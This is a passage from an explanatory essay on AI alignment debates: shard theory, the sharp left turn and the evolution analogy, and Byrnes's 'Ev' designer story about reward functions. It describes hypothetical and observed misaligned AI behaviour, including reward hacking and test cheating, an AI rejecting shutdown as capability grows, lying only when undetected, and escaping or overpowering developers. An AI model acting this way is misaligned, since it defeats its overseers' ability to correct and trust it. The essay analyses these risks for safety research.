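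Pope expects ordinary training to favour simple wishes of this kind, because neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs don't change much when their inputs change slightly. He thinks a policy of always being honest, which is the same in every conversation, would be easier to learn than a policy of lying whenever the listener won't notice, which depends on small details such as how much the listener knows.

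Filan objected that an AI could follow another simple policy, doing whatever people will rate highly. People sometimes rate bad answers highly, so to do what they really want, the AI would have to keep track of their mistakes. By Pope's own reasoning, that would be the more complicated policy. Pope agreed that training pushes an AI towards highly rated behaviour, but he doubted that this would lead it to seize control of the ratings. He expected it to repeat the kinds of thinking that had earned good ratings before, much as the maze agent kept going to the top right.

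That answer may address the most dramatic failure, but not Filan's more ordinary concern. If raters often reward flattering or misleading answers, an AI will also repeat the kinds of thinking that lead it to flatter and mislead people.

Pope thinks shard theory shows that a combination of prediction and reinforcement learning can produce real values. He doesn't claim that it rules out evil values, because some people are evil and a correct theory of human values has to allow for that. The rest of his optimism comes from his experience with AI models and from what researchers know about neural networks. He reported, for example, that successive OpenAI models had become better at refusing to press an imaginary button that would make them hate humans.

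Byrnes was less confident. In his 2022 response to the overview, he said it was unclear whether training a planning agent up to AGI with the best-known methods would lead to certain doom. He called this attitude optimistic by Yudkowsky's standards but not by anyone else's.

The two are also thinking about different kinds of AI. Pope has in mind systems like language models, which learn mostly by prediction and then receive a little reinforcement learning. He thinks the brain learns in much the same way, and cites studies in which language models' activity predicted brain activity in people reading the same text. Byrnes has worked on the assumption that such models will stop improving before they become dangerous, and that researchers will then turn to designs that rely more on reinforcement learning.

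The brain studies may show that people and language models learn similar representations of language, but not that they have similar rewards, which is what Byrnes is worried about. Pope advises copying the process that produces human values, and compares this to copying a painting by hand, which may reproduce texture or smell that a photograph would miss. But if innate drives are an important part of that process, developers would have to copy them too.

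### How Pope and Turner have changed their views

Turner mostly stopped writing about the theory. He said he had burned out before getting past the basics, partly because readers told him everyone already knew them, and had decided to get experimental results instead. One critic complained that shard theory was just a new name for the idea that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb, and not even a hypothesis. Turner thought this overlooked his main interest, which was how such rules could combine to produce intelligence.

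Turner still maintains that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Language models now often cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that gives the expected answers to a set of tests without solving the problem. Turner argues in his later essay that this is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

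A commenter replied that some newer models seem to want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to earning reward than to doing what the user intended. The commenter didn't expect them to tamper with the reward signal itself, but thought that such models could become dangerous for much the same reasons as models that do.

Turner has become more optimistic about alignment since 2022, but he also considers reward-seeking more likely. He had argued that an agent would form other desires before it learned what reward was. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also includes many stories about AIs that pursue reward at all costs, and the models might come to act like those AIs.

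He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that mainly seeks reward. He has said he would be proven wrong if researchers showed that a system trained in the usual way chooses reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time, in a wide range of situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

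## Does human history support a sharp left turn?

Shard theory is about how a learner comes to want things, and the sharp left turn is about what happens to those wants when the learner becomes far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans have already gone through such a turn, and that human motives drifted away from what natural selection favoured.

### From apes to the Moon

For millions of years, natural selection favoured apes whose behaviour spread their genes, and then one lineage began to reason about almost anything. Soares points out that humans could build rockets without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Brains that had evolved for life in small bands were good enough to reach the Moon. He adds that humans with machines far outdo other animals even on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry.

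Human motives didn't generalise in the same way, as the use of contraception shows. Soares expects something similar with AI. He thinks a team will eventually train a system that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats, and that the good behaviour it learned earlier won't carry over.

Yudkowsky emphasises that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness late. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he writes that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff and didn't immediately cause the divergence. That came later, with a short burst of new technology that included contraception. If AI follows the same course, a long record of good behaviour won't be much reassurance.

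A single example can't establish a general pattern, so the two men also offer a reason to expect one. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at wrong goals. Suppose an AI designs footbridges and overestimates the strength of steel. A bridge sags, contradicting the AI's prediction, and training corrects the belief. Now suppose the AI is right about the steel but wants praise from the town council and doesn't care whether anyone gets across the river. Its bridges are just as sturdy and please the council just as much, so training doesn't correct the goal. The AI would behave differently only when it found an easier way to get praise.

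Both men think that good reasoning has a fairly simple core, which many kinds of training will lead to, but they see nothing similar that would draw an AI towards the goals its developers intended. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games. It teaches them not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove them from the game. When the AIs' abilities increase sharply, they retain the lesson about wishful thinking because it is useful for nearly any goal, but they lose the lesson about accepting shutdown because an AI can't achieve much once it is off.

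Developers can supply some of the missing correction. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that natural selection could not penalise a taste for ice cream, because ancestral humans had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise an AI for pursuing the wrong things. This advantage is limited to faults that developers notice in time. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear late, because an AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a good chance of succeeding.

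Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the pair's 2025 book still uses the analogy with human evolution. The relevant chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* criticises the chapter and proposes comparing training with deliberate animal breeding instead. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can see which puppies bite and breed from the others, whereas natural selection never selected humans for caring about fitness. But breeders, too, see only behaviour, so this comparison weakens the chapter's argument without refuting it.

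### Why Pope considers the human jump a special case

Pope agrees that human abilities took off, but he thinks the cause was specific to evolution. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. In other animals, the results are lost at death, but human culture preserved some of them. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, that is still the product of about 120,000 updates, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

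On this account, brains had been improving steadily for a long time, and no individual suddenly became much cleverer. Instead, people became able to pass on what they had learned. A grandmother could tell her grandchildren which roots were poisonous, so they didn't have to find out for themselves.

AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training a learner for a billion steps, deleting it, and making one small change to the design of the next. Each new model starts from random weights, but training it usually takes far more computing power than training the last one. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, reusing all the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest.

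Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, as evolution did. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to design safe fuel tanks, but they can't learn how from the clowns' record. He says that to repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose training signal contained no reference to human values, give it about a billion times the optimising power of the process that built it, and then leave it unsupervised.

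Pope also rejects the usual account of human motives, in which evolution trained people in one environment and modern life then tested them in another. Nobody alive today grew up among prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and each brain starts learning afresh, so Pope regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data. In his view, a man who prefers video games to raising children hasn't abandoned a goal his brain once learned.

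### Two ways AI could still take off

Pope allows that AI might improve very quickly for other reasons. AI systems could do a growing share of AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply once they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could seek out its own training data, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can.

He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a form of learning many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. Developers can also experiment with early versions of both. He expects the gains to be less general, too, because he thinks people became so versatile by gradually widening what each generation could learn from, and that an AI would likewise need new data before it became good at new things.

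For similar reasons, Pope expects alignment techniques to keep working as AI improves. He listed eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicted that no advance would conflict catastrophically with any technique. For example, if developers find a better balance between a model's size and its training data, training on human ratings should still work. He made an exception for methods that inspect a network's internal workings, since a new design may need new methods. He did not report tests of these predictions, but he urged researchers to start testing such pairs.

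He was more worried about AIs that choose their own data. Values come largely from training data, and if each model learns from the output of the one before, small changes could build up over many rounds.

### Was culture the missing piece?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, called Pope's version of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Other animals also pass on more than genes: young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make the same one. Kulveit took this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. He found it odd that no earlier species had passed on more knowledge if doing so was such an easy way to gain an advantage.

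Kulveit suggested that human ancestors may have stumbled on something more specific, such as symbolic language. He imagined a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits cast a spell that raised an ancestor's fitness by 50%. An ape could have more than enough memory for the spell and still not know it. Whoever found it would get the whole benefit at once. If culture began in a similar way, sudden jumps look more likely, perhaps for AI too. Kulveit argued that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to say whether it did, and that Pope's conclusion holds only if we do understand it.

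Pope replied that the channels other animals use to pass things on to their young are already full. A beaver benefits from inheriting a dam, but its own young will inherit much the same dam, so the advantage never grows. Human culture could pass on more with each generation. Kulveit doubted that capacity was the limit, and thought language might be more like a software update. He pointed out that people have taught sign language to apes, whose brains were evidently general enough to learn it.

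Pope's reply explains why progress was so fast once knowledge could build up. It doesn't explain why only humans reached that point, and he said he hadn't set out to. The question matters a great deal for AI, because if a small discovery was enough to start human culture, an AI might also be one small discovery away from a much faster kind of progress.

### How much can one example prove?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), argued that human history should make us at least a little more worried about AI. His reason was that we would surely be less worried if human abilities had instead grown slowly and steadily for millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes.

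Pope answered that the imagined history is close to impossible. On his account, evolution was bound to produce a jump once culture could accumulate, whether or not powerful learners in general tend to make such jumps. The dispute is easier to see with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(human jump | general tendency) / P(human jump | no general tendency)

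Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a general tendency towards sharp left turns, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the human jump was 90% likely with that tendency and only 10% likely without it, it was 9 times as likely with the tendency, so the odds rise to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If Pope is right, the jump was 90% likely either way, so the chance stays at 20%. Someone who shares Kulveit's doubts might give Pope's explanation a 50% chance of being right. Without a general tendency, the jump would then be 50% likely, halfway between 10% and 90%. That makes the jump 1.8 times as likely with the tendency as without it, and the chance of the tendency rises to 31%.

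These numbers are only illustrative, but something like the last case seems the most reasonable, since we know so little about how culture began. Human history would then be some evidence for a sharp left turn, though much less than Yudkowsky takes it to be. Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen anyway, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the jump.

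Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's three conditions were too strict. In his view, an AI might escape control without being a billion times more powerful than the process that built it, and it wouldn't matter whether anyone had created it deliberately. Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, and hadn't claimed this was the only way AI could go wrong.

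Mowshowitz and Pope also disagreed about Pope's two exceptions. Mowshowitz thought AIs that do AI research were much like people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that seek out training data were like parents preparing lessons for their children. He thought many fast copies of a human-level AI researcher could bring about superintelligence within years, which seemed to him fast enough to count as a sharp left turn. Pope replied that a sharp left turn requires both rapid progress and a breakdown of the AI's earlier good behaviour.

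Mowshowitz wasn't reassured by the idea that modern people are fresh training runs. If they are, what a learner ends up wanting depends heavily on its data and circumstances, and developers keep changing both as they train more capable systems. This baffled Pope, who couldn't see where an AI's values would come from if not from its data and circumstances. Pope has a good case that contraception doesn't show a learner losing a goal it had already learned, but that doesn't show that developers will get similar values from one training run to the next.

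### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes thinks Pope has left out part of the explanation. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he argues that open-ended progress has three ingredients: generation (producing new ideas and passing them on), selection (keeping the better ones), and accumulation (using those as the starting point for further ideas). Evolution has the same ingredients, with mutations in place of ideas.

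Suppose a potter in a village tries mixing sand into her clay. Others notice that her pots crack less often, and soon every apprentice starts with sandy clay and experiments from there. The village's pottery wouldn't improve if people copied cracked pots as eagerly as sound ones, however well they taught each other, and it wouldn't improve for long if they went back to plain clay every spring.

Pope's argument, as Byrnes summarises it, is mostly about generation. People pass on ideas at a much higher rate than other animals. Language models resemble people in this respect, so Pope sees no reason to expect another jump. Byrnes agrees that an AI that can take in and produce ideas is already a big deal, even if people have to sort them. But he thinks an AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge. In January 2025, he judged that publicly available models didn't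 have all three to any significant degree, so he expected the important transition to come later.

Byrnes uses the same three ingredients to restate the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares. Unlike chimpanzees, humans acquired all three and, without outside help, invented everything from the scientific method to nuclear weapons and condoms. He calls the result a self-generated distribution shift, because people's own discoveries took them outside the conditions in which their drives had evolved. Their abilities kept working because the same methods of investigation suit both 17th-century physics and 21st-century biotechnology. Experiments can expose a false theory in either field, but they cannot show that a goal is bad.

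Byrnes also denies that the human jump was a single event. People have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they keep inventing things that change how they live, and he sees no end to this. Pope can accept that progress continues, since his one-time event was only the release of learning that used to go to waste. They disagree instead over whether AI still has something similar to release. Pope sees no large waste in how developers use their computing power. Byrnes expects AI to gain an ability it does not yet have, which might need no more computing power than AI already uses.

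### Mathematicians in a locked building

Byrnes illustrates that ability by imagining a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without outside data. But its programmers had given it a chess simulator that could detect checkmate, so it always had the correct result of a game to learn from. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, provides similar feedback for mathematics, but people developed mathematics over many centuries without any such tool.

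They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. The alternative is to judge ideas by new evidence, such as the result of an experiment. Natural selection works only by trying things out, mathematicians without proof checkers use only discernment, and most other researchers use both methods.

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. AI has since proved several, but his distinction still matters. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a 2026 OpenAI proof that came with a Lean version. He complains that he gained no understanding from the Lean proof, and that the paper spent pages on routine setup but introduced its crucial construction without drawing attention to it. A proof checker can establish that a result is true, but not which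 idea is most worth building on. In law, business or military strategy, there is no checker even for the result.

In Pope's account, an AI that teaches itself must be better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can then make many attempts, keep the best, and train on those. He expected this to work until the AI's scores no longer matched the real quality of its work, which would happen sooner in fields without an easy test. Byrnes calls this part of the explanation, but adds that the ability to recognise good work can improve too. People who spend years thinking about mathematics get better at telling which ideas are promising, even without a proof checker.

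If Byrnes is right, Pope's second route to a fast takeoff could be much faster than Pope expects. Pope thought an AI would struggle to master a new field without gathering data from it. Byrnes takes this to mean that counting an AI's experiments would measure how far it had gone beyond human knowledge, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". He compares evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements. In his own neuroscience research, he often finds that the data he needs have already been published but badly analysed.

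In his review, Byrnes imagines a cynic who objects that philosophy, economics and law have made hardly any progress in fifty years because they lack clear tests. Byrnes says this is much too strong but has "a kernel of truth". He adds that a few people may see the right answer from hints, but it can take an undeniable experiment to convince everyone else, and without one a bad theory can persist indefinitely.

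The locked-building example also works best for mathematicians. A group of chemists could spend a useful month rethinking old results, but eventually they would need a laboratory. The example shows that people can make progress without new data, but not how far an AI could get that way in bioengineering, one of the fields that Soares expects a dangerous AI to master.

### What Byrnes accepts from each side

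Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about the evolutionary analogy, though he is happy to use evolution as an existence proof. He would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

He takes seriously the optimists' claim that good values can extend further than abilities do. For instance, he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI that had really learned that preference could apply it long before it was able to make a plague.

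Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nothing corrects a wrong goal the way experiments correct a wrong belief. He also accepts that an AI's discoveries could severely strain motives that had seemed sound, and he isn't sure that an AI's wish to be helpful would survive many rounds of new ideas and options. Human evolution is a poor guide here, since programmers will choose an AGI's reward function with some purpose in mind. Byrnes therefore retells the story with a fictional designer in place of evolution.

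## What changes if evolution is replaced by a designer?

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who sets out to make human beings 100,000 years ago, when real people already had roughly modern bodies and brains. She wants her humans to have high inclusive genetic fitness. Fitness is relative, so she can't raise it for everyone at once. Instead, she aims for a design in which no small change to one person would spread that person's genes better if everyone else stayed the same.

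Ev begins with a learning algorithm that lets people gradually make sense of the world and act well in it. She then thinks for a long time about the reward function and settles on the familiar innate drives, such as pain and a taste for sugar, each with a sensible purpose. She watches some groups of humans live in Africa, fixes a few faults and adjusts some settings. Then she leaves and doesn't look at them again until 2025.

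Byrnes matches the story to AI as follows:

| Story of Ev | Future AI |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers who build an AGI |
| The innate drives she chooses | The reward function they write |
| What a person learns in a lifetime | The AGI's training |
| An adult, who never stops learning | A "trained" AGI, which never stops learning either |
| Ev's absence for 100,000 years | A period in which AGIs work things out and act without detailed human understanding and approval |
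| Modern desires that Ev didn't foresee | Desires of the AGI that its programmers didn't foresee |

The trial in Africa corresponds to testing an AGI before release.

Pope's main complaint about the evolutionary analogy was that brains never learned from genetic fitness. The same is true of Ev's humans, but this makes them more like an AGI, which will learn from the reward function its programmers wrote to achieve their goal rather than from the goal itself. Ev is also intelligent, so nobody can dismiss her mistakes as those of a blind process.

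The evidence in Ev's story is the real history behind it, in which people with much the same brains came to live very differently. Her surprise isn't evidence, because she is fictional.

Byrnes first told the story in 2023, during an argument about Soares's prediction that AIs would care about odd things that had merely gone along with their training signal, much as people care about ice cream. A critic answered that people learn to like ice cream because eating it rewards them, which is a much less worrying explanation. Byrnes agreed that evolution was a poor analogy but still found the prediction plausible, and he invented Ev to defend it using lifetime learning alone. The 2025 version adds a claim about where cultures tend to drift and a discussion of whether Ev should be pleased.

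### What would surprise Ev

When Ev returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky, or about the exact design of a tattoo. She might have guessed that people would worry about their luck and looks, but she couldn't have predicted these particular interests, most of which do little harm to her plans.

The designer also finds people altering her design. Some take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger she gave them, Adderall because they don't like how their attention works, or hormonal birth control because they don't want to be so fertile. Byrnes grants that she had some warning, since people in her test environment already had a few mind-altering drugs and methods of contraception. But she would have learned little about what people would do with a pharmaceutical industry from watching someone chew a leaf in ancient Africa.

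New technology accounts for many more surprises. Ev designed the sense of taste for the foods available in Africa, and it worked well there, but she didn't plan for ice cream or Coca-Cola. She made new places and beautiful views rewarding so that people would explore their surroundings, but a teenager now satisfies the same drives by exploring a video game landscape from the bedroom.

Byrnes thinks Ev could have noticed that ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more strongly and directly than what came before. He calls this reward hacking, meaning that people satisfy a drive without doing what the drive was for. Individuals can resist, as he does with cocaine, but he claims that cultures often drift this way given enough time and technology. He doesn't explain why, but competition is probably part of it, since a company whose biscuits are slightly harder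 to stop eating will tend to sell more of them. Cultures can also reverse this drift, as many have with cigarettes.

So far the drift has affected social drives less than appetite. Puppies and social media satisfy social drives a little, but people's deepest values still centre on other people. Byrnes became more worried as he wrote, because AI companions might change that. The chatbot company Character.ai had said it was handling 20,000 queries a second, and he expected later products to have expressive faces and voices. If artificial friends could displace human ones, an AGI with human-like social drives might also find a substitute for the people it was supposed to care about.

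Ev has made other species, including wasps and trees, and she always comes back after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Occasionally a species changes its own surroundings, for instance by digging holes that very slowly alter the soil. Humans have done this faster and more wildly than any other species, and Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would shock Ev even more.

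### Did Ev fail?

Byrnes observes that if people explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Lacking that desire hardly mattered in ancient Africa, but it matters more now that people can reshape their surroundings.

Soares proposes a harsher test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Suppose someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept at once. Most parents love their children and would still love them if the children somehow exchanged their DNA for silicon.

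Soares also draws a stronger conclusion about AI, which he treats as a separate and more controversial claim. He thinks the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. A small difference between two goals may not matter while the AI has few options, but it matters more when the AI can pursue its own goal to an extreme. We can't really test the claim against human history, because people have never had that much power.

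Kaj Sotala defends a more favourable view of humans in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour. There are 100 moths, with 120 copies of a gene variant for lightness and 80 of a variant for darkness. The breeder picks mostly light moths, and their reproductive cells carry 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. Fitness here is the number of new copies for each old one:

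light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted light moths. The light variant has the higher fitness, but the two fitness values measure how strongly the breeding favoured light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fitness. Sotala argues that natural selection likewise favours particular traits, and that these depend on the circumstances. One commenter objected that natural selection favours a moth's colour because the colour helps it survive and reproduce, so reproduction is closer to the real target than colour is.

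Sotala's better argument is that people today are still weighing the same desires as their ancestors, under different conditions. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. People also needed to want children and to want to protect them, and these desires always competed with others. Infanticide limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work, generally wanted larger families than foragers. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

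A reply to Sotala accepted that the drives had persisted but argued that this was the problem, because the same drives that used to produce many surviving children now produce fewer. An AI's motives might likewise stay the same while its behaviour changed, for instance once people could no longer switch it off. Sotala agreed that behaviour can depart from its original purpose when circumstances change. He rejected only the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an almost complete departure.

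Birth rates give some evidence of how large the departure has been. The world average has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, were below that level, according to United Nations figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* South Korea's rate is about 0.8. If it stayed there and nobody moved in or out, every 100 people would be followed by about 38 in the next generation, then 15, then 6. Chad and Somalia, at the other extreme, have rates of 5.9.

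Global fertility may have just fallen below replacement level. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the 2026 rate at no more than 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They put the replacement level at about 2.20 because the usual figure of 2.1 assumes the low child mortality of a rich country, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains. The United Nations estimate for 2026 is slightly higher, at 2.23, and the two economists acknowledge that the gap is within measurement error. They expect the population to keep growing until about 2056, when it would reach roughly nine billion.

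These figures don't show that people have stopped wanting children. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports that Natalia Kanem, head of the United Nations Population Fund, attributes low birth rates to a lack of real choices rather than a lack of desire. Her explanation supports Sotala's account of human motives. But it would hardly reassure Ev if people still wanted children and other things regularly took priority.

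Jacob Cannell thinks the number of people alive matters more than their motives. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out. But if only one species has ever developed advanced technology, there would be no such ruins whether or not the tendency existed.

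The main objection to Cannell is that natural selection doesn't favour large populations as such. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more children than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's fertility a little as it spreads, would take over even if the whole species dwindled. Cannell replied that humans have done well on any reasonable measure, and that if too many people stopped having children, the genes of those who still wanted children would become more common. That safeguard is missing from Ev's story, because the design stays fixed after she leaves.

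Katja Grace uses an even broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She admits that people devoted to spreading their genes would use their present wealth to raise fifty children each. But she considers natural selection, in the widest sense, to favour whatever continues to exist, and humanity might last a very long time and spread to other galaxies. One commenter replied that survival is useful for nearly any goal, so we should expect capable creatures to seek it whatever they were selected for. The commenter would be far more optimistic about AI developers' success if they only wanted an AI that was good at surviving, but developers want something much more specific.

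The example of children made of silicon also has a weakness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that natural selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever material carries them, and most people do want there to be future people much like themselves. The fairest verdict seems to come from a reader of that essay, who wrote that humans produce children far more reliably than chance would explain, but far less than they could, and that whether to call that alignment is a matter of interpretation.

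### Is surprise enough to justify pessimism?

Byrnes declines to say whether Ev failed. Suppose people replace their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute called XNA. Ev might be delighted if she wanted them to spread any sort of genetic molecule, but it would be a catastrophe if she wanted DNA in particular. Either goal could have led her to design the same humans, and since she is fictional, nobody can say which she had. He thinks the lesson is that she would be surprised, and that AGI programmers might be too.

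Surprise alone doesn't justify pessimism, however. People are often surprised by what their grandchildren care about, but they don't usually consider it a disaster. Byrnes himself notes that every generation entrusts the future to the next without knowing what it will do. Most people are fairly comfortable with this, presumably because they expect their descendants to have much the same capacity for love and guilt as they do.

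Surprises justify pessimism only if we have reason to think they will mostly be bad. The drift towards reward hacking gives us one, because it leads away from what the reward was meant to promote. Ev's reward for sweetness was a stand-in for nourishment, and Coca-Cola triggers it while providing little nourishment. If a reward function is a stand-in for human welfare, an AGI with enough options may find similar ways to satisfy the drives it produces without helping anyone. The danger also depends on how powerful the AGI is. A person with an unexpected passion for astrology can't do much damage, but people might be unable to correct an AGI that had become far more capable than they were.

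Both reasons depend on what programmers put in the reward function. If an AGI's drives made it care about people in a way that substitutes could not easily satisfy, its programmers could be as surprised as Ev and still be glad they had built it.

### Could programmers do better than Ev?

Ev should arguably have predicted much of this. Anyone who rewards people for eating sugar might expect them to look for stronger sources of it. Byrnes hopes programmers will be more careful but doubts that all of them will be. He says that, despite repeated warnings from critics, LeCun keeps proposing drives that would obviously make an AGI callous and power-hungry. Byrnes also thinks Ev's mistakes look obvious mainly in hindsight. An AGI could invent technologies and change society in ways its programmers never considered, and it is hard to predict what someone will choose from options nobody has seen.

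Programmers can test an AGI more thoroughly than Ev tested people. They can put it in simulated situations and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings. Byrnes supports this but doesn't think it can provide much confidence. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own thoughts, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that ran a company would have to keep learning about new subjects for years, and he compares the resulting changes in its goals to how a person's values change over decades. Testing its answers to individual questions might not reveal such changes.

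*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a broader objection to arguing from analogies. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, but it would be absurd to use that fact to estimate the casualties of a particular war when there are reports from the battlefield. Researchers can likewise study how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations. One commenter on Byrnes's review noted that language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, which are a far more detailed guide to human wishes than the few crude drives Ev supplied. Byrnes answered that current models had not yet gone through the transition he was worried about, so their behaviour couldn't settle the question. His reply is reasonable if he is right about the transition, but it also means that good behaviour in current models is hardly evidence against his view.

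He takes supervision more seriously, because Ev did none for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) describes her absence as a case of optimisation slack, the room a learner has to develop before the process training it corrects it. Natural selection left an enormous amount of slack because each of its steps contained whole lifetimes of learning. Developers leave much less when they rate every answer an AI gives, but they would leave far more if they let the AI choose its own training data and change how it learns.

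*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes measuring the effect by training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation. A commenter doubted that the disagreement was really about the amount of slack. The commenter thought optimists such as Pope might change their minds if they believed there was a lot of it, but Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be reassured to learn that there was only a little. They would still ask whether people could and would use the remaining time to correct the AI.

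Byrnes agrees that close supervision would prevent the problem if the supervisors always understood things as well as the AI did and kept correcting its motives. He doubts this can last. Once AIs can judge and build on their own ideas without help, they may develop some that their supervisors don't understand. An AI would then have to explain these ideas, choosing which facts to mention and which comparisons to draw. A supervisor who approved a plan based on that explanation would be relying on the AI's judgment as well as their own.

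Programmers might also be able to give their creation the intended goal directly, which Ev couldn't do. Her humans had no concept of genetic fitness that she could attach a desire to, whereas a trained AGI would have concepts such as "human flourishing". One of Byrnes's ideas is roughly to get the AGI thinking about that concept and then adjust its motivation system to make the thought as attractive as possible. He says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive every later discovery, including whatever the AGI concluded when it reflected on itself. Nobody has ever fixed a learned concept in a person's mind as a permanent goal, so there is no historical precedent for judging whether it would survive.

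## What would programmers have to put in the reward function?

According to Byrnes, evolution wrote the human reward function, but the builders of a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function themselves. This function would take up very little of the source code but have an enormous effect on how the AGI behaves. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates this with AlphaZero, which scores +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swapped the two signs, the same program would become very good at losing.

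The rules of a board game define winning, but nothing comparable defines caring about people, and no instrument can measure it. Byrnes thinks that every reward function proposed so far would produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

### Why an AGI would be ruthless by default

Byrnes gives his reasons in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Such an AI might found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the actions that work.

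Byrnes thinks only two explanations of an AI's competence work in practice. The AI may have learned to imitate skilled people, which is where he thinks language models get most of their ability. Otherwise it relies on consequentialism, meaning it prefers certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. A brain-like AGI would rely on consequentialism because it would plan ahead and learn from reward.

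An AGI that searches this way will use any method that works, unless another of its desires counts against that method. Byrnes calls this ruthless, and it doesn't require hatred. An AGI that only wants its user to be happy will drug the user by force if that is the surest way to achieve it.

Rules change in a similar way. Programmers may want the AGI to learn that it is bad to lie, but Byrnes expects it to learn that it is bad to get caught. Suppose a company trains an AGI to sell insurance. The AGI gets 2 points for each sale and loses 10 whenever a supervisor catches it lying. If p is the chance of getting caught, a lie that wins a sale earns on average:

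2 − 10p

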